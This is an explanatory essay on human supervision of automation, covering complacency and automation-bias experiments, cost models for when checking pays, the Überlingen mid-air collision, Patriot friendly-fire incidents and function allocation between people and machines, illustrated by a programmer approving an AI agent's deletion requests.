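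To argue without circular reasoning that lost awareness caused an error, a researcher has to decide beforehand what the person needed to know, then measure whether she knew it without using the error as evidence. The researcher also has to measure people who did not make the error. If they knew just as little, lack of awareness can't explain why only some people made the error.

To judge whether someone is complacent, researchers need to know how often she checks and how often she should. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that missed signals alone don't prove complacency, because even someone who divides her attention as well as possible will sometimes be looking elsewhere. In the gauge experiment, each fault lasted ten seconds. A person who glanced at the gauges at regular intervals and recognised every fault she saw would catch a third of them by looking once every 30 seconds,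 and about 83 per cent by looking once every 12. These are close to the detection rates of the constant and variable groups, respectively. But the experimenters recorded key presses, not glances, so people in the constant group may have looked less often, or they may have looked and failed to see the fault.

Even a record of their glances would not show whether looking every 30 seconds was complacent. That depends on the failure rate, the stakes, and how much the person's other work would have suffered if she had looked away from it. The variable group did better without a measurable loss on the other tasks, which suggests that the constant group could have checked more often without doing worse on them. The programmer's employer could measure her checking directly by recording whether she opens the settings file before she approves a deletion.

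## The first experiments on automation bias, 1994 to 2001

In the gauge experiment, the automation failed by giving no alert. Aids can also give false information, and a NASA simulation gave an early hint of how flight crews respond to a persuasive aid. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, studied computer checklists that keep track of skipped items. Crews in their simulation had to decide which of two engines was more badly damaged and needed shutting down. The trade publication Aviation Today later printed figures that seem to come from this simulation, though it credits them to other researchers. Among crews whose equipment automatically sensed the aircraft's condition, 75 per cent shut down an engine, compared with 25 per cent of crews with paper checklists.

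Kathleen Mosier, a psychologist at NASA's Ames Research Center, then began a long collaboration with Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago. *Automation and Accountability in a Low Fidelity Flight Task* (Heers, Marchioro and colleagues, 1994) was an early conference paper from their group.

### A shortcut in judgment

The group borrowed its main idea from research on heuristics, which are rules of thumb that replace a hard judgment with an easier one. Heuristics save effort and usually work, but they lead to predictable errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, proposed that people use an aid's messages as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". For example, a pilot might accept the computer's message about an engine instead of working out the engine's state.

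This account attributes both kinds of error to one habit, relying on the computer's warnings to decide whether there is a problem. A pilot who does this will act on a false warning and miss a problem that triggers no warning. Research on complacency had concentrated on missed failures and explained less about why someone would carry out a wrong instruction.

Skitka told Aviation Today that people like to take short cuts. The article also gives social explanations from her group's work. People tend to make less effort when they share a task, and may treat the computer as a team member that has taken over part of the responsibility. They may also obey it as an authority that they believe is smarter than they are. Another possible explanation in the article is self-doubt, since a pilot who hasn't been following events closely may assume that he, not the computer, has missed something. These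 explanations imply different remedies. For example, a second person might help if the problem is mental effort, but could make things worse if people try less hard when they share responsibility.

### Airline pilots and a false engine fire

The group's best-known experiment, published in 1998, used pilots who flew "glass cockpits", in which computer screens replace most of the traditional dials. The pilots made simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. At one point the crew-alerting system, which displays engine readings and warnings, falsely indicated an engine fire.

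The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could reveal an engine fire. According to Aviation Today, virtually all the pilots shut down an engine anyway. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

The pilots therefore knew the right rule but did not follow it. A shortcut would explain this, but so might urgency, because pilots are under more pressure to act quickly during a fire warning than when answering a questionnaire. The simulator may also have made the warning more believable. Engine fires are very rare on real flights, but pilots in an experiment have good reason to expect a staged emergency.

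When the pilots described how they had reached their decisions, they were also likely to "remember" expected cues that had not appeared. A pilot who believes an engine is on fire knows what else he should have seen, and may remember seeing it. An overseer's own account is therefore poor evidence of what she checked. The programmer who approved the deletion might sincerely recall confirming that nothing used the folder, when she had only read the agent's request.

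### Imposed and felt accountability

Earlier research had found that people are less prone to many biases when they expect to justify themselves to others. The group therefore tested whether making some of the pilots accountable in this way would reduce their errors, and found no significant difference.

Some pilots said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they dealt with the automation, whatever the experimenters had told them. These pilots were more likely to check the automation against other information and made fewer errors. Mosier and colleagues reported a similar pattern in parallel studies of students and commercial pilots. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) also reported less bias among people who saw themselves as accountable.

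The title of that last paper makes accountability sound like a proven remedy, which goes further than the evidence from the pilots. Pilots who reported feeling more accountable checked better, but the researchers could not assign that feeling as they assigned the experimental conditions, so it may not have caused the better checking. A conscientious pilot may both feel accountable and check carefully, or a pilot may report feeling accountable because he remembers having checked. The researchers also looked for this relationship only after the demands they imposed had shown no effect. An employer who requires the programmer to sign her name to every approval would be copying the measure that failed with the pilots, and could not assume that signing would make her feel accountable.

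### Students with and without an aid

Researchers need to compare the same events with and without an aid to find out whether it makes people less vigilant. Skitka did this in the experiment with 80 students whose overall results appeared earlier. Each student used a joystick to keep a circle centred on a moving target, pressed a button whenever a symbol on a map passed a waypoint, and watched gauges for pointers entering a red zone. These three tasks filled three quarters of the screen, and for half the students the last quarter showed messages from the aid. Every student flew two five-minute practice runs and then eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes.

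| | With aid | Without aid | What Skitka counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unannounced events missed, out of 6 | 2.44 | 0.18 | No response of any kind |
| Wrong directives followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | Not applicable | The response that the aid called for |
| Ordinary events correct, out of 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 | The right response |
| All events correct, out of 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 | A mixture of these standards |

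The aid was 94 per cent reliable both in announcing events and in its directives. Of the 39 students whose commission errors Skitka analysed, nine (23.1 per cent) followed all six wrong directives, and only one followed none.

Skitka did not count it as a miss when a student pressed the wrong button during an unannounced event, because the student had at least noticed something. This scoring is sensible for measuring vigilance, but it doesn't measure accuracy. Subtracting the ordinary events from the totals leaves a score of 5.64 out of 12 on the test events for students with the aid and 11.83 for students without it. The first figure is the number of unannounced events that students with the aid noticed (3.56) plus the number of wrong directives they did not follow (2.08). The second is almost perfect, although students without the aid got only 82 per cent of the ordinary events right.

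The most likely explanation is that any response to an unannounced event counted as correct in the total. If so, the unaided students noticed nearly all of these events but did not necessarily press the right button. This distinction matters to anyone using these rates to calculate the combined reliability of a person and an aid. The aided group's overall lead of five points would probably have been slightly larger if Skitka had required the right button for every event.

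Overestimating the aid can't explain these errors. On average, the students thought it announced about 81 per cent of events and gave correct directives about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure for both was 94 per cent. Telling them the true figure would have given them a reason to rely on the aid more.

The students' other answers fit the idea that they had handed over responsibility. Those who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and waypoints followed more of its wrong directives (a correlation of 0.66, where 1 is a perfect relationship). Those who thought the aid gave more wrong directives followed fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44). Skitka wrote in her summary that students who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but her table shows the reverse. The students answered these questions after the flights, though, so anyone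 who had caught several wrong directives would naturally estimate that there were more.

Two results fit poorly with the theory that people use an aid to save effort. Students with the aid rated the work as difficult as students without it did, and said they had tried just as hard. They also checked the gauges less, which might have freed attention for the joystick task, but they did not do significantly better at it.

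### A second person, a warning and a prompt to verify

Students with the aid missed about four in ten unannounced events. Two such students watching independently would both miss fewer than two in ten. But people often work less hard at a job they share. Skitka cites an experiment in which people watching for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

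Skitka tested this with 144 students, all of whom had the aid. Of these, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. In each pair, one student used the joystick and buttons, while the other helped watch for events and worked through multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. Skitka told some students that they could check the aid's directives and others that they must. She told a third group that they must check, and also explained omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half the students saw the word "Verify" with every directive.

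Pairs did no better than individuals on either kind of error, and the word "Verify" made no measurable difference. Overall, students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong directives. Skitka adds that a simulator study of professional two-pilot crews also found automation bias, though it had no solo pilots for comparison.

The multiplication problems may partly explain why the second student didn't help. In the gauge experiment, people supervised automation well when they had nothing else to do. A co-pilot whose only job was to watch might have caught more errors, but few workplaces employ someone for that.

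Training that explained the errors did seem to help. Students who received it followed an average of 2.59 wrong directives, which was still more than two in five. The average was 3.31 for students told they must verify the directives and 3.84 for those told they could.

The effect was weaker than Skitka's statistics suggest. She reports an *F*, which compares the differences between groups with the variation inside them, of 12.80, but her averages and standard deviations, with 32 individuals or pairs in each group, give about 3.8. An *F* of 3.8 is still unlikely to be chance, and the trained students did clearly better than those with the ordinary instructions. But their advantage over the students told they must verify is small enough to be chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that explaining the errors works better than a firm instruction to check.

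The published accounts also conflict over which errors training reduced. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's journal article on the crew experiment, *Automation bias and errors* (2000), agrees with the NASA report that training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A conference report from the same programme says that training reduced omission errors in students. The NASA report deserves more weight because it gives the average commission errors for each training group. It is also easier to see why training would reduce commission errors. A directive prompts a trained student to remember the warning and look at the gauge, whereas she would have to keep looking throughout the flight to catch an unannounced event.

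Still, the experiment does not rule out that training reduces omission errors. The students varied so much that two training groups would have had to differ by about one missed event out of six for the difference to be statistically significant. Training could have prevented a quarter of the omissions without Skitka being able to detect it.

### Not looking, or looking and discounting

People can follow a wrong directive because they never look at the other evidence, which Skitka calls "short-circuited" analysis, or because they look at it but trust the computer more, which she calls discounting. Putting the evidence in front of people should help those who don't look, but those who discount it will reject it wherever the designer puts it.

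Skitka tried to separate the two by giving students written scenarios that contained all the evidence. In one scenario, 70 students imagined flying a twin-engine aircraft. They hear a bang and smell smoke, and the computer reports that engine 1 is on fire, but the gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. Each student chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of this story. The versions varied the accuracy of the computer (90, 80 or 50 per cent), the accuracy of the gauges (the same three levels), and whether the nearest airport was close or far away.

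The students mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. Skitka scored each choice as +1 for following the computer and −1 for following the gauges, and the average was 0.01. Two other scenarios, each with different students, gave averages of −0.01 (a car, 69 students) and 0.04 (a nuclear reactor, 61 students). Skitka concluded that people do not generally discount evidence because it comes from a gauge, so the students in the flight task had probably failed to look at the gauges.

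Some students could have favoured computers and others gauges without the average showing it. In the aircraft scenario, individual scores clustered around 0.33 and −0.33. The two sources were equally reliable in six of the 18 versions, the computer was more reliable in another six, and the gauges were more reliable in the remaining six. A student who always followed the more reliable source would score exactly 0.33 by choosing the computer whenever the two were equal, or −0.33 by choosing the gauges. Skitka took the clusters as a sign of systematic personal preferences, but the design allows a simpler explanation, in which many students' preferences affected their decisions only when the sources were equally reliable.

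These results support the view that people don't look, but they come from a much easier task than the flight task. Each student read both sources, along with their exact reliability, and had no joystick to distract her. The flight task also gave clear information about reliability, since the instruments were always right, but students had to remember this while doing several other things. People at work rarely know, for example, that their gauges are right 80 per cent of the time and their computer 50. They have to judge the reliability of each themselves, and could trust the computer too much.

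Skitka did not record what the students in the flight task looked at. Some of them may have looked at the right gauge without taking in what it showed, as people did in later experiments. The pilots' false memories are also ambiguous, because a pilot who "remembers" a sign of fire may have misread a display at the time or invented the memory afterwards.

### A preference for action

Commission errors may also have come from a preference for acting over waiting, which has little to do with computers. The aid usually told people to do something, while the instruments often implied that they should do nothing, so people with this preference would have tended to follow the aid. The aircraft scenario could not test this explanation because both the aid and the instruments called for action.

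In the car and reactor scenarios, Skitka told half the students that the computer had raised an alarm while the gauges looked normal, and told the other half the reverse. The students tended to act on the warning, whichever source it came from. They shut the reactor down in a little over two thirds of their choices, whether the computer or the gauges had shown the overheating.

The risks also affected the students' decisions. In the car scenario, they favoured pulling over in a safe neighbourhood, even when the less reliable source reported a fault, but had no clear preference in a dangerous neighbourhood. In the reactor scenario, they favoured a shutdown more strongly when an overheating reactor could release radioactivity.

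Skitka calls this an action bias, because the students sometimes went against the more reliable source. But following the more reliable source is not always the best policy. Suppose a reactor is as likely to be overheating as not before anyone reads the instruments. A source that is right 80 per cent of the time reports overheating, and an independent source that is right 90 per cent of the time reports that all is well. The probability of overheating is then

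(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31.

The reactor is probably fine, but a shutdown is still the better choice if ignoring a real fault would be more than two and a quarter times as bad as a needless shutdown. A release of radioactivity is far worse than hours without electricity, so at least some of what Skitka measured looks like ordinary caution. The case for a shutdown would be weaker if overheating were rarer, but the students had no information about how often it happened.

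In the aircraft scenario, by contrast, shutting down either engine by mistake was equally dangerous, so the better source was always the right one to follow, and most students followed it.

A preference for action may have contributed to the false engine-fire result, since an unnecessary shutdown is usually less dangerous than an untreated fire. It can't explain errors in the flight task where both the right and wrong responses were actions. When three gauges entered the red zone together, for example, the right response was to press a reset button. Skitka reports that students who had done this correctly many times would press a different button if the aid told them to.

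### Students and staged failures

Most of the participants were students who took part for course credit. In the first flight experiment, they had ten minutes of practice and lost nothing by making a mistake. The pilots in the engine-fire study had years of training, yet nearly all of them made the error. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), which reviews these and later experiments, also reports that complacency occurs among experts as well as novices, and that simple practice doesn't remove it. Inexperience is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. However, the direct comparison between people with and without an aid came from students, as did the rates of missed events and wrong directives. Pilots or doctors doing familiar work could have quite different rates.

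The test events were also unusually frequent and easy to check. In the first experiment, the aid failed 12 times in 67 minutes, and each failure gave the students a chance to learn to check. Many aids used at work fail far less often, and people who seldom see a failure would probably check even less. The evidence contradicting the aid was on the same screen as its message, and the students knew that this evidence was always right. The programmer would have to search for her evidence and then decide whether the settings file was up to date.

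These features make the students' many errors more striking, but they don't show that errors would always be more common at work. The students had only ten seconds to respond to a gauge event, while also keeping a moving target centred. The programmer can take as long as she likes over a request, and can stop writing her own code while she reads it. The experiments provide good support for the finding that people with an aid overlook evidence they could easily have used. But the students followed about 65 per cent of the wrong directives in one task with one aid, so that figure is not a reliable estimate of how often the programmer will approve a bad command.

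## Reasonable actions that are wrong for the whole system

An overseer who approves a bad command usually has reasons that seem good to her at the time. *Local rationality* is the principle that people's actions make sense given their knowledge, goals and attention when they act. Woods and Cook trace it to two older ideas. In the 1950s Herbert Simon argued that human rationality is bounded, because nobody can consider every option or gather all the relevant evidence. Allen Newell later proposed that people use their knowledge to pursue their goals. A person can therefore act rationally from her own point of view and still make a serious mistake.

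Several factors could together explain why approving the deletion makes sense to the programmer. She might know that the billing program keeps files in odd places but not think of it when she reads the name "cache_old". Woods and Cook call this *inert knowledge*, which a person has but doesn't recall when it matters. She is focused on her own code, and the request looks like the previous eleven, so she has no reason to shift her attention. She also has two conflicting goals, clearing the disk before lunch and protecting the company's files, and only the first has a deadline.

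Dekker has made this principle the basis of his approach to accidents. He asks investigators to find out why an action made sense to the person who took it, which is difficult once they know how things turned out. Woods and Cook describe a 1991 study in which Caplan, Posner and Cheney asked anaesthesiologists to judge other doctors' care. The anaesthesiologists rated the same care as substandard when the patient did badly and acceptable when the outcome was neutral.

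Local rationality explains why someone skipped a check, but whether she should have made it depends on how much time and effort checking takes and what it prevents.

### How often a good monitor would look

Moray and Inagaki argue that missed signals alone don't prove complacency. By their standard, a person is complacent only if she looks less often than an optimal monitor, who divides her attention to minimise the total loss from looking and from missing things. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their objection that calling behaviour complacent amounts to blaming the operator for failing to detect signals.

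A simple model shows how to find the best rate. Suppose a pump fails once in 100 hours on average, each hour of undetected failure costs $800, and looking at the pump's gauge costs $1 of the operator's time. If she looks every *T* hours, a failure goes unnoticed for *T*/2 hours on average, so

cost per hour = 1/*T* + (1/100) × 800 × *T*/2 = 1/*T* + 4*T*.

This is lowest when *T* is half an hour. An operator who checks every half hour may still find that the pump failed 29 minutes ago. An investigator who knows only about the delay and the damage might call her complacent, but checking more often would have cost more than it saved.

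If the pump failed once in 400 hours instead, the best interval would be one hour. Failures would be a quarter as frequent, but she should check half as often as before. Greater reliability justifies less checking, but in this model the reduction is less than proportional.

Researchers have tried to apply the standard to multi-task experiments. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (2004) modelled the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, and compared it with how earlier participants had behaved. Participants whose automation had constant, high reliability monitored less efficiently by the model's measure.

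The study also found that, unlike in the pump example, the best strategy did not depend on how reliable the automation was. A model's optimum depends on the costs and failure patterns its designer puts in, so anyone who calls a person complacent by this standard also has to defend those figures. In other laboratory comparisons, the intervals at which people looked differed significantly from the optimum. These intervals rose and fell with the optimal ones for everyone who only monitored the process, but for only three of eight people who also controlled it.

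### When a check is worth its cost

An overseer who approves requests faces a simpler problem, because she can decide about each request separately. Let *p* be the chance that a proposal is wrong, *L* the loss if a wrong proposal goes through, and *C* the cost of checking. If she approves without checking, the expected loss is *pL*. If she makes a check that always finds the error, she pays *C* and avoids the loss. Checking is therefore worthwhile when

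*pL* > *C*.

A check that finds only a share *h* of the errors saves *phL*, so the condition becomes *phL* > *C*. A superficial check can fail to meet this condition even when a thorough one would meet it.

Suppose that opening the settings file costs the programmer $1 of her time, that one deletion request in 1,000 is harmful, and that a harmful deletion costs her employer $20,000. She bears the full cost of checking because it delays the work her manager judges her on. But she bears only 2 per cent of the loss, as embarrassment and extra work that she would pay $400 to avoid.

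| | Whole organisation | Programmer |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one check | $1 | $1 |
| Loss from a harmful deletion | $20,000 | $400 |
| Average loss that a check prevents | $20 | $0.40 |
| Is it worth checking? | Yes | No |

If she skips the check on 1,000 requests, she saves $1,000 worth of time and costs the organisation $20,000 on average. She hasn't misjudged the risk or trusted the agent too much. With these figures, checking would be worthwhile for her only if she bore more than 5 per cent of the loss.

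Her employer could increase her share of the loss by punishing bad approvals, but she might then protect herself by refusing good requests too. Cutting the cost of the check to less than 40 cents would also work, and would not give her this reason to refuse. For example, if the approval screen showed the reference to the invoices, she could check in a few seconds.

The programmer also has to estimate *p*, and she can learn very little about it from her morning's experience. She has about a 99 per cent chance of seeing eleven harmless requests in a row if one in 1,000 is harmful, and still has a 57 per cent chance if one in 20 is. At the higher rate, a check would save her $20 on average, so skipping it would be a mistake even by her own figures.

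### Two checks that are not independent

Designers often add a human overseer because two checks seem much safer than one. Suppose a designer knows that an aid fails to announce 6 per cent of events and that people working without the aid miss 3 per cent. If the two checks were independent, the share of events that both missed would be

0.06 × 0.03 = 0.0018, or 0.18 per cent.

These are the rates from Skitka's experiment with 80 students, but the 3 per cent comes from students who had no aid. Those who had one missed 40.7 per cent of the events that it failed to announce. The correct calculation is

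0.06 × 0.407 ≈ 0.024, or 2.4 per cent.

The result is more than 13 times worse than the designer expected. The designer multiplied correctly, but the second number should have been the chance that a person misses an event *when she has the aid and it has stayed silent*.

Two checks can also fail together because the same problems are hard for both, as when fog hides a pedestrian from a car's camera and its driver. That can't explain this result, since students without the aid noticed nearly all of the same events. The aid changed how students worked, and those who had it noticed about as many events as someone who looks for six in every ten and notices 97 per cent of those.

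The combined miss rate of 2.4 per cent is only slightly better than the 3 per cent the designer expected from a person alone, and it excludes the cases where students followed wrong directives. The aid still improved the students' total score, so a designer could reasonably keep it, but could not count on the person as an almost perfect backup.

Improving the aid might not help as much as the designer hopes either. If engineers halved its miss rate to 3 per cent, but people relied on it more and missed 81 per cent of the events it still missed, the combined miss rate would be 2.4 per cent. This could happen under the checking rule because each look would be less likely to find anything, so a person would have less reason to look. The figures come from students doing one laboratory task and would differ elsewhere. But in any workplace, a designer who wants to know how well a person backs up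 a machine has to measure her performance while she is using it.

### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev 154 carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were flying at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, on paths that crossed near the town of Überlingen. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both.

Each aircraft had a traffic alert and collision avoidance system, or TCAS. *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (Inagaki, 2005) explains that TCAS obtains the position and altitude of nearby aircraft from their transponders. If it detects a threat, it issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction to climb or descend. If both aircraft have TCAS, the units coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". The pilots must carry out the manoeuvre themselves.

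Germany's accident investigators reconstructed the last minute from the flight recorders in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | Controller begins telling the crew to descend quickly | |
| 21:34:56 | Pilot starts down; TCAS says to climb | TCAS says to descend |
| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats the instruction; crew acknowledges it | Descending |
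| 21:35:10 | Descending | TCAS says to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | Descending | Crew reports a TCAS descent to Zurich |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS says to climb faster | Descending |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died. Three seconds after the first order to climb, the Tupolev's copilot had pointed out that the system's instruction was to climb. The instructor, who was in command, replied that the controller was "guiding us down". The pilot flying briefly pulled back on the control column, and the descent stopped getting steeper, but he pushed the column forward again after the controller repeated his instruction. The copilot, who was right, was sitting behind the pilots and had no official duties on that flight.

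The crew's decision to obey the controller was understandable. His job was to keep aircraft apart, and he had told them to descend because of crossing traffic. They had begun to obey before TCAS issued a conflicting instruction, and he repeated his own just as they were discussing the conflict. He also told them that the traffic was at their two o'clock, ahead and to the right, although the Boeing was on their left. This could have suggested that there was another aircraft they hadn't found.

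The controller's plan would have worked if the Boeing had stayed level. The Tupolev had descended 1,110 feet by the time of the collision, so it would have passed well below. But the Boeing's pilots were correctly following a separate advisory to descend. They first reported this 13 seconds before the collision, so the controller could not have learned it from them earlier. The Tupolev's crew did not tell him about their own advisory, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

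The TCAS plan would also have worked if both crews had followed it. Even if the Tupolev's crew had ignored both the controller and TCAS and stayed level, the Boeing would have passed about 1,100 feet below them. The planes collided only because one crew followed the controller while the other followed TCAS. In the terms used earlier, the Tupolev's descent was a wrong intervention.

Inagaki notes that pilots may disregard an advisory when they are sure it is wrong. But he stresses that doing the direct opposite is dangerous, because the system has coordinated the two aircraft. Ignoring an advisory removes the pilot's own half of the manoeuvre, but doing the opposite can cancel the other crew's half as well.

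In its *Investigation Report*, the bureau argued that TCAS makes sense only if crews worldwide comply with its advisories. It wanted a single procedure in which the crew complies immediately and then tells the controller. Consulting the controller first could use up the time needed to avoid a collision. According to Inagaki, an advisory comes 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, and pilots should respond within five seconds. No crew could investigate a disagreement between a controller and a computer in that time, so crews need a rule beforehand for which one to follow.

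The BFU found that the rules from the international aviation authority, national regulators, the manufacturer and the operators were incomplete and partly contradictory. It also blamed the air navigation company for tolerating for years the practice of leaving one controller on duty on quiet nights while the other rested. The controller noticed the conflict too late and spoke only 43 seconds before the collision.

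Telling this crew to be more sceptical of automation would not have helped them. It would also be unsafe to conclude that people should always follow automated instructions when time is short.

### Patriot batteries in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Patriot uses radar to track and classify aircraft and missiles so that its crews can destroy hostile ones. It had misclassified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar. A British military inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

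*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses Patriot as an example of a commission error. It attributes such errors partly to organisations, whose training, doctrine and procedures can lead people to favour the system's judgment. It contrasts the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's management of its Aegis combat system, which favoured human judgment. The Navy's approach still carried danger, and Aegis is the paper's example of harm from a bias against automation.

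The checking rule helps explain a Patriot crew's situation. A check takes the programmer a minute, but a crew that spends a minute checking a real missile may be dead before it finishes, so the danger of checking grows with the chance that the system is right. The crew will probably die if it fails to fire at a real missile, while strangers will die if it fires at an aircraft mistaken for one. Even a crew that cares about those strangers has a strong reason to accept the machine's classification.

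At level 5 on Sheridan's scale, the machine launches a missile only if the crew consents, so the crew formally holds the final authority. But if the crew has no time to obtain independent evidence, the machine's classification largely decides the outcome. Army planners effectively chose how much authority to give the machine when they decided what the crew would know and how much time it would have. Asking the crew to be more careful would not have given it another way to identify the aircraft.

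### The case against allocation by lists

When a machine supplies both the evidence and the deadline for a decision, it affects the judgment of the person deciding. The Fitts list doesn't account for this effect. Patriot's designers could have used the list to justify having the machine track the target and a person decide whether to fire, because machines respond quickly and people exercise judgment.

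In 2002 Dekker and Woods argued that lists of what people and machines each do better cannot produce a good division of work. Such lists assume that people and machines have fixed strengths, and that a designer can hand one task to a machine without changing the rest of the work. But automation changes what people do, which skills they keep and what they need to know. An engineer who compares people and machines before introducing an aid is assessing people who will work differently once they have it, as the students with Skitka's aid did.

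Dekker and Woods wanted designers to spend less effort on dividing tasks between people and machines and more on how they would work together. They didn't think a longer or more precise list would solve the problem. A designer could assign separation to the controller and last-second avoidance to TCAS without ever considering what the Tupolev's crew should do when the two disagreed.

Other methods of allocation have similar weaknesses. Inagaki describes *leftover allocation*, where designers automate everything they can and leave the rest to people, and *economic allocation*, where they choose the cheapest arrangement. Neither takes much account of what people are like. Comparing the abilities of people and machines takes more account of the operator, but someone who is better than a machine at one time may be worse at the end of a long shift or under time pressure. Inagaki therefore argues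 that designers need to decide who does what and when.

One example is a system that prevents combat aircraft from hitting the ground. It warns the pilot to pull up and takes control only if the pilot does not respond. It is designed this way because a normally competent pilot may have lost consciousness or be looking the wrong way.

Landry (2021), in *System Modeling to Identify Agent Functions in Complex Human-Integrated Systems*, notes that engineers still have no universally accepted method of function allocation. Researchers have instead set out requirements that any allocation should meet. Each person and machine must be able to perform its tasks, separately and together, even at the busiest moments. The allocation must also suit the way the work changes over time, and designers should settle it early, before building technology that would be expensive to change.

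Designers also need to count the work of coordination. Suppose the programmer's agent saves her 20 minutes by tidying the disk, but she has to answer twelve requests. If each takes 20 seconds to read and another two minutes to recover her train of thought, she loses 28 minutes. A designer who counted only the tidying would conclude that the agent had reduced her workload. Coordination can also add work when people are already busy. For instance, when a controller gives a crew a new route, the pilots may have to reprogram the autopilot while talking to him and finding new charts.

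Designers also have to compare who carries out a task (authority) with who has to answer for the result (responsibility). A company can give a machine authority to act but cannot make it answer for the consequences, so a person usually remains responsible. If she can't tell whether the machine is right, she has to trust or reject it without good grounds, and people will probably call either choice human error if it turns out badly. Woods and colleagues call such situations "responsibility-authority double binds".

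A designer can avoid this bind by giving the person the information, time and power to check the machine, or by not pretending that the person is checking it. Landry describes fighter aircraft too unstable for a human to fly without a computer. Nobody expects the pilot to monitor the computer's calculations, and if it fails, the pilot ejects. Engineers therefore have to make the computer reliable without counting on a human to catch its errors. Putting a person's name on every approval can make it easier for a company to overlook how little that person is able to catch.

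### Can local rationality excuse anything?

Local rationality can seem to excuse any action, because an investigator who can decide afterwards what a person knew and wanted can make almost anything look reasonable. Dekker criticised investigators who inferred complacency from the error it was supposed to explain. It is just as circular to conclude that a person had good reasons because people always have them.

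The explanation therefore needs evidence from before the outcome. At Überlingen, the voice recording shows that the instructor knew about the order to climb and was following the controller instead. Investigators can also look for *fixation*, a pattern Woods and Cook describe in which people persist with a mistaken assessment despite opportunities to revise it. The Tupolev's crew had such opportunities when TCAS ordered them to climb and again when it ordered them to climb faster. An investigator can both state that the crew failed to use these opportunities and explain why.

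Knowing why someone acted does not show that their reasons were good enough. Woods and Cook define rationality from the point of view of the person acting, and explicitly not by whether the action follows a policy or procedure. A pilot who knowingly breaks a clear rule to get home early is using his knowledge to pursue a goal, but his airline can still discipline him.

It also helps to ask what other people would have done in the same situation. In Skitka's experiment, 38 of the 39 students whose commission errors she analysed followed at least one wrong directive. Replacing any one of them with another student would probably have made little difference, so it makes sense to look for the cause in the task rather than in the individual students.

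A harder problem is that designers and managers also have local reasons for what they do. The book by Woods and colleagues opens with a parable in which an operator enters the wrong number and blows up a machine. Enlightened people blame the managers and designers, but don't know how to respond when they protest that they followed the rules of their profession, had deadlines to meet and couldn't have known what would happen.

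Part of an answer is that these people had much more time than the Tupolev's crew, who had 36 seconds between the first order to climb and the collision. The managers in Zurich presumably had reasons for letting one controller work alone, since there was little traffic at night. But they could have reconsidered the practice on any day over several years and asked what would happen if two aircraft needed attention at once.

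## Attention and the degree of automation, 2005 to 2018

The early experiments on complacency and automation bias did not record what people looked at, so researchers could only guess whether someone who missed a problem had checked for it. Dietrich Manzey, a psychologist at the Berlin Institute of Technology, and his colleagues used a task that could show whether people had checked.

### A task that records every check

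The participant supervises a space capsule's simulated life-support system, which normally keeps the oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within range by itself. When a valve sticks or a sensor fails, an alarm comes on, and the participant has to find the cause and order the right repair, which takes a minute. Meanwhile she controls the affected part by hand. She also has to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appears.

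In most versions, an aid diagnoses the fault for the participant. She can check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but each stays hidden until she clicks on it and disappears again after ten seconds. The computer logs her clicks. The researchers worked out beforehand which readings a person needs to confirm each diagnosis. Simple faults require two readings, and harder ones three or four. For the hardest, she also has to adjust the system and see how it responds.

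The researchers can use the log to calculate what share of the necessary checks a person made, even when the aid was right. If she approves a correct diagnosis after making half the checks, she gets a perfect score on the task, but the researchers can see that she might also have approved a wrong one.

Manzey and colleagues summarise two studies that Bahner led in 2008 using this kind of task. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 21 per cent of the participants followed it in one study and 75 per cent in the other. Most of them had skipped some of the necessary checks. People who had never experienced a failure of the aid, for example during training, were more likely to skip checks. The gap between these rates, in similar tasks from the same research group, is a good reason not to quote either as the normal rate of commission errors.

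### Three aids and one wrong diagnosis

In 2012 Manzey and colleagues published two further experiments. For the first, they divided 56 engineering students into four groups of 14. One group had an aid that only diagnosed the fault. The second group's aid also listed the steps for repairing it, and the third group's aid also carried out those steps once the student confirmed. The fourth group worked without an aid. The experimenters told everyone with an aid that it was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

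The students worked through five 40-minute blocks, each with six faults. Everyone worked by hand in the first and last blocks. In the three blocks between, the aids diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong.

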